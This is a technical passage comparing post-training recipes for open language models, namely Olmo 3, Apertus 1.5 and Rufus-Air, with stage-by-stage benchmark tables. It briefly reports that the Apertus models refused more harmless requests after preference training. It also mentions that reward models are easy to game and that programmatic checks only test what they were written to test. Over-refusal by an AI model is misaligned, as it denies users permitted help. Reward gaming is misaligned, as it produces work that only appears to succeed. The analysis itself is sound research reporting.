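The Allen Institute for AI established the pattern for these recipes with *Tulu 3* (2024). Its recipe starts with SFT, then trains on preferences between the SFT model's answers and other models' answers. It ends with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the preference stage mainly raised chat scores, and the last stage was a small run to improve core skills such as mathematics. In Geng and colleagues' tests, the preference data raised the 8B model's score by about six points.

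The institute's next family follows the same order on a larger scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of assistant built from one pretrained model: Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. The 7B Think model trained on 2.27 million demonstrations, 200,000 preference pairs and 104,869 reinforcement learning prompts. For Instruct, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.2 million demonstrations and 260,000 pairs, and the reinforcement learning stage used 171,950 prompts.

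In the preference pairs for the Think models, the preferred answer always comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model, as in Geng and colleagues' experiments. No judge compares the answers. The Instruct data adds pairs that a GPT model judged.

The newest of the three recipes comes from a Swiss project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe models of 8 and 70 billion parameters that also understand images and audio. The project put reinforcement learning before preferences:

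1. SFT uses a text mixture of 3.7 million conversations, plus image and audio data.
2. Reinforcement learning uses about 349,000 prompts with checkable answers.
3. DPO uses about 245,000 prompts. In the online version, the 8B model writes 12 answers to each prompt, a language model scores them for helpfulness, and the best and worst form a pair. The 70B model first trains on stored pairs and then does the same with eight answers.
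4. The 8B model has a short extra stage based on the Apertus charter, a published statement of how the model should behave. A judge writes feedback on an answer, and the model learns to give that answer the probabilities it would have given it after reading the feedback.

Neither Olmo 3 nor Apertus 1.5 trains a separate reward model.

### The change at each stage

The table gives each model's score after SFT and the change in points from each later stage. Chat is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, instruction following is IFEval, and maths is MATH, a set of competition problems. Safety is the developers' own safety score for Olmo and ToxiGen for Apertus. Higher ToxiGen scores mean less toxic output.

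| Model and stage | Chat | Instruction following | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B**, SFT | 42.2 | 87.7 | 74.4 | 92.1 |
| then DPO | +27.5 | −0.4 | +12.2 | −3.2 |
| then reinforcement learning | −9.9 | +1.5 | +6.8 | +0.6 |
| **Olmo 3.1 Think 32B**, SFT | 69.1 | 83.9 | 95.6 | 64.8 |
| then DPO | +9.5 | −3.3 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| then reinforcement learning | −9.5 | +13.2 | +0.3 | +18.3 |
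| **Apertus 1.5 8B**, SFT | 20.0 | 80.2 | 35.2 | 53.8 |
| then reinforcement learning | +0.6 | +5.6 | +4.5 | +19.5 |
| then DPO | +12.1 | +3.8 | +4.9 | +8.6 |
| then charter stage | +10.0 | +0.4 | −3.2 | −0.2 |
| **Apertus 1.5 70B**, SFT | 22.6 | 83.5 | 38.0 | 77.7 |
| then reinforcement learning | +3.3 | +7.3 | +7.8 | +6.1 |
| then DPO | +33.5 | −1.0 | +7.0 | +3.0 |

Small changes in score between stages mean little, because the same model's score varies from run to run. Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times each and found an average standard deviation of 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval.

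The preference stage produced most of the chat gains. By the log-odds conversion, the Olmo models after DPO would beat their SFT versions 76% of the time (Instruct) and 62% of the time (Think). The Apertus models would beat the checkpoint just before DPO 65% of the time at 8B and 81% at 70B. The Olmo scores are corrected for answer length, but the Apertus scores in the stage-by-stage tables are not labeled as corrected. The 70B Apertus model's chat answers grew from 253 to 495 tokens during this stage, so longer answers may account for some of its 33.5-point gain.

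Reinforcement learning then reversed some of Olmo's chat gains. The developers trained the 32B Think model for 750 steps and later extended the run to 2,300. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 78.6 after DPO to 74.2 at 750 steps and 69.1 at 2,300, the same score it had after SFT. Over the extension, its score on IFBench, a harder test of instruction following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Comparing only the SFT model with the final one would suggest that preference training had not improved chat.

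The large safety gains from preference training that Llama 2's developers and others reported are mostly absent from these recipes. The Instruct model already scored 92.1 after SFT, which left little to gain, and DPO lowered the score. The two biggest rises came from reinforcement learning, but neither prompt mixture had a safety category, so the rises look like side effects and shouldn't be credited to a safety reward. The Apertus models refused, over the preference and charter stages, many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

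Xu and colleagues checked their recipe by splitting the benchmarks into 37 that guided development and six that they never consulted. On the development set, reinforcement learning raised the average score by 2.0 points at 8B and 3.1 at 70B, and DPO raised it by 5.5 and 5.9. On the other six, reinforcement learning raised the average by 2.0 and 2.5 points, and DPO by only 2.4 and 0.7. DPO may have gained less on these six because they include no chat test, which is where it helps most. But the team also chose its DPO settings using the development scores, which may have inflated DPO's gains on that set.

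### DPO, more SFT, or both

Ettinger and colleagues ran two experiments that separate the effects of the training stages better than comparing successive checkpoints does. One tested whether the Think model's preference data would have worked equally well as demonstrations. An early 7B SFT model averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. Further SFT on only the preferred answers lowered the average to 64.5, with lower scores on every benchmark, while DPO on the preference pairs raised the average to 72.9.

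Their explanation is that the preferred answers were weaker than the data the model had already seen. That isn't obvious, because Qwen3 32B, which wrote those answers, averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks, 13 points above the student. Geng and colleagues had found that SFT helps when the teacher is stronger than the student, but it didn't help here.

The other experiment ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model with and without DPO first:

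| | No reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

The gains from DPO and reinforcement learning almost add up. DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it. Each combination had a single run, and the experiment didn't test DPO after reinforcement learning, the order that the Apertus project used.

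### Checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning only needs a number for each answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, note that developers can either specify this number by hand or learn it from data. A reward model is the learned kind. For Olmo 3, the hand-specified kind works like this:

- In maths, a program compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
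- In coding, the system runs the submitted program on a set of tests.
- In instruction following, small functions check each constraint, such as a word limit, and return 1 only if the answer meets them all.

Such a reward has no preference data behind it, so gains from it say nothing about the value of people's choices. It also pushes the model in a different way. Suppose the SFT model answers a problem correctly with probability p. Putting a reward of 1 or 0 into the exact solution from the first section gives

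share of correct answers = p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

With p = 0.25 and β = 0.5, the share of correct answers rises to 71%. The probability of every correct answer grows by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. So in theory, a checkable reward can't shift a model from muddled correct answers to clear ones, but a reward model that has learned the difference can. In practice, training does change style, because the same network produces all the answers. The 70B Apertus model's chat answers shrank from 367 to 253 tokens during reinforcement learning, and DPO then lengthened them.

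GRPO also needs problems of the right difficulty, because it compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. If all eight are correct, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. For the 7B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues therefore removed problems that it solved in more than five of eight attempts.

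The team also dropped the KL penalty, which most of the reward-model experiments relied on, and found that this did not cause over-optimisation. Checkable rewards still aren't safe in general, because a program only checks what someone wrote it to check. When the team trained on instruction-following prompts alone, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Adding chat prompts, with a language model scoring the responses from 0 to 1, kept both high.

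### Crediting the right stage

Those chat prompts make up 20% of the Think model's reinforcement learning data and 29% of the Instruct model's. The last stage of Olmo 3 therefore trains partly on a model's judgements, although its reward is mostly checkable, and the stage totals don't show how much each kind of reward contributed.

Preference training can also improve skills that a program could check. On AIME 2025, a hard school mathematics competition, the 32B Instruct model scored 8.2 after SFT, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. DPO accounted for about 30% of the gain and reinforcement learning for about 70%. The developers built the Instruct model on top of the Think SFT model, which scores 66.2 when it can reason at length. Both later stages may therefore have partly recovered a skill that the Instruct SFT data suppressed, rather than added a new one.

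The Apertus project studied the same question for instruction following by running several kinds of training from one 8B SFT checkpoint. Multi-IF is a test with instructions spread over several turns.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with checks | 85.8 | 83.0 |
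| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO matched reinforcement learning on IFEval, although its judge scored only how helpful each answer was and no program checked the constraints during training. A higher score on a test that a program can check therefore doesn't prove that a program-checked reward caused the gain, and developers have to look at what each stage trained on.

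### DPO against an explicit reward model

This table also suggests why PPO beat DPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. PPO uses an explicit reward model and trains on new answers generated by the policy itself. Online DPO also trains on new answers, but with a judge instead of a trained reward model. It gained about six points on IFEval, while DPO on stored pairs gained nothing. Much of PPO's advantage may therefore come from training on new answers.

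The comparison is confounded by a change of judge. The stored pairs came from 24 other models, and a 235-billion-parameter judge scored them on four qualities. The online judge had 27 billion parameters and scored only helpfulness. Xu and colleagues found that the smaller judge matched or exceeded the larger one on public preference tests, so a weak judge for the stored pairs is an unlikely explanation. Fresh answers didn't always help. Online DPO applied directly to the 70B model produced short, brittle answers, so that model trains on stored pairs first.

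The best example of a current recipe with a separate reward model is *Rufus-Air*, a release from Amazon. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public pretrained model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. They started with SFT, followed by six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use. They trained against a reward model last because they considered it the easiest reward to game and wanted the model to spend the least time on it.

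The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download. The team trained with GRPO on 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ignored the preferences recorded there, and reduced the reward for overlong answers. They kept the checkpoint from the 29th iteration. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the results on Arena-Hard v2 against answers from an early GPT-4:

| Arena-Hard v2 | Before | After | Implied win rate, after against before |
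|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% | 62% |
| Creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% | 64% |

The team's other monitored benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points. The gain is about the size Google's human raters found at equal length in 2024, and here the starting model had already been through seven stages. However, the gain isn't measured against SFT, and the judge was a language model.

### When the reward model can't judge the prompts

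Chang and colleagues also tried other prompts with the same reward model, and the choice of prompts mattered a great deal. They first measured the average gap between the reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers in three public preference datasets. The gap was 6.7 on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, 5.0 on a set of Chatbot Arena votes and 4.2 on Anthropic's data.

HelpSteer3 looks like the best choice by that measure, but in training its reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The researchers think this happened because HelpSteer3's instructions were broader and more complex, which made it too hard for the reward model to score the policy's new answers consistently. Google had similarly found that a reward model's accuracy on stored pairs poorly predicted how good the resulting policy was.

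They had the same problem with instruction-following and agent tasks, where the reward model couldn't tell whether an answer met complicated constraints. Even Anthropic's prompts worsened coding and instruction following until the team filtered out examples with missing or degenerate answers. They don't give scores for these failures, so the size of the damage is unknown, and they didn't compare reward models of different quality on the same prompts.

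### What closed laboratories disclose

The OpenAI and Google experiments described earlier included SFT baselines, but outsiders know less about recent systems. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) write that the training data, methods and evaluation protocols of GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark remain opaque. Outsiders can't calculate how much preference training added to these models without an SFT checkpoint or its scores on a known test. The Instella team released checkpoints from its SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning stages.

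Companies that release a model's weights usually disclose more about its training than those that don't, but rarely the whole recipe. Qwen 3 32B has no public pretrained version. When a pretrained version is public, other teams can build their own SFT baseline, which can be hard to beat. Chang and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base on nine million public examples with SFT alone. Their model scored 5.3 points higher than the developer's official release on IFEval and 24.2 higher on IFBench, but 5.7 lower on graduate-level science questions. The official release had also been trained with reinforcement learning.
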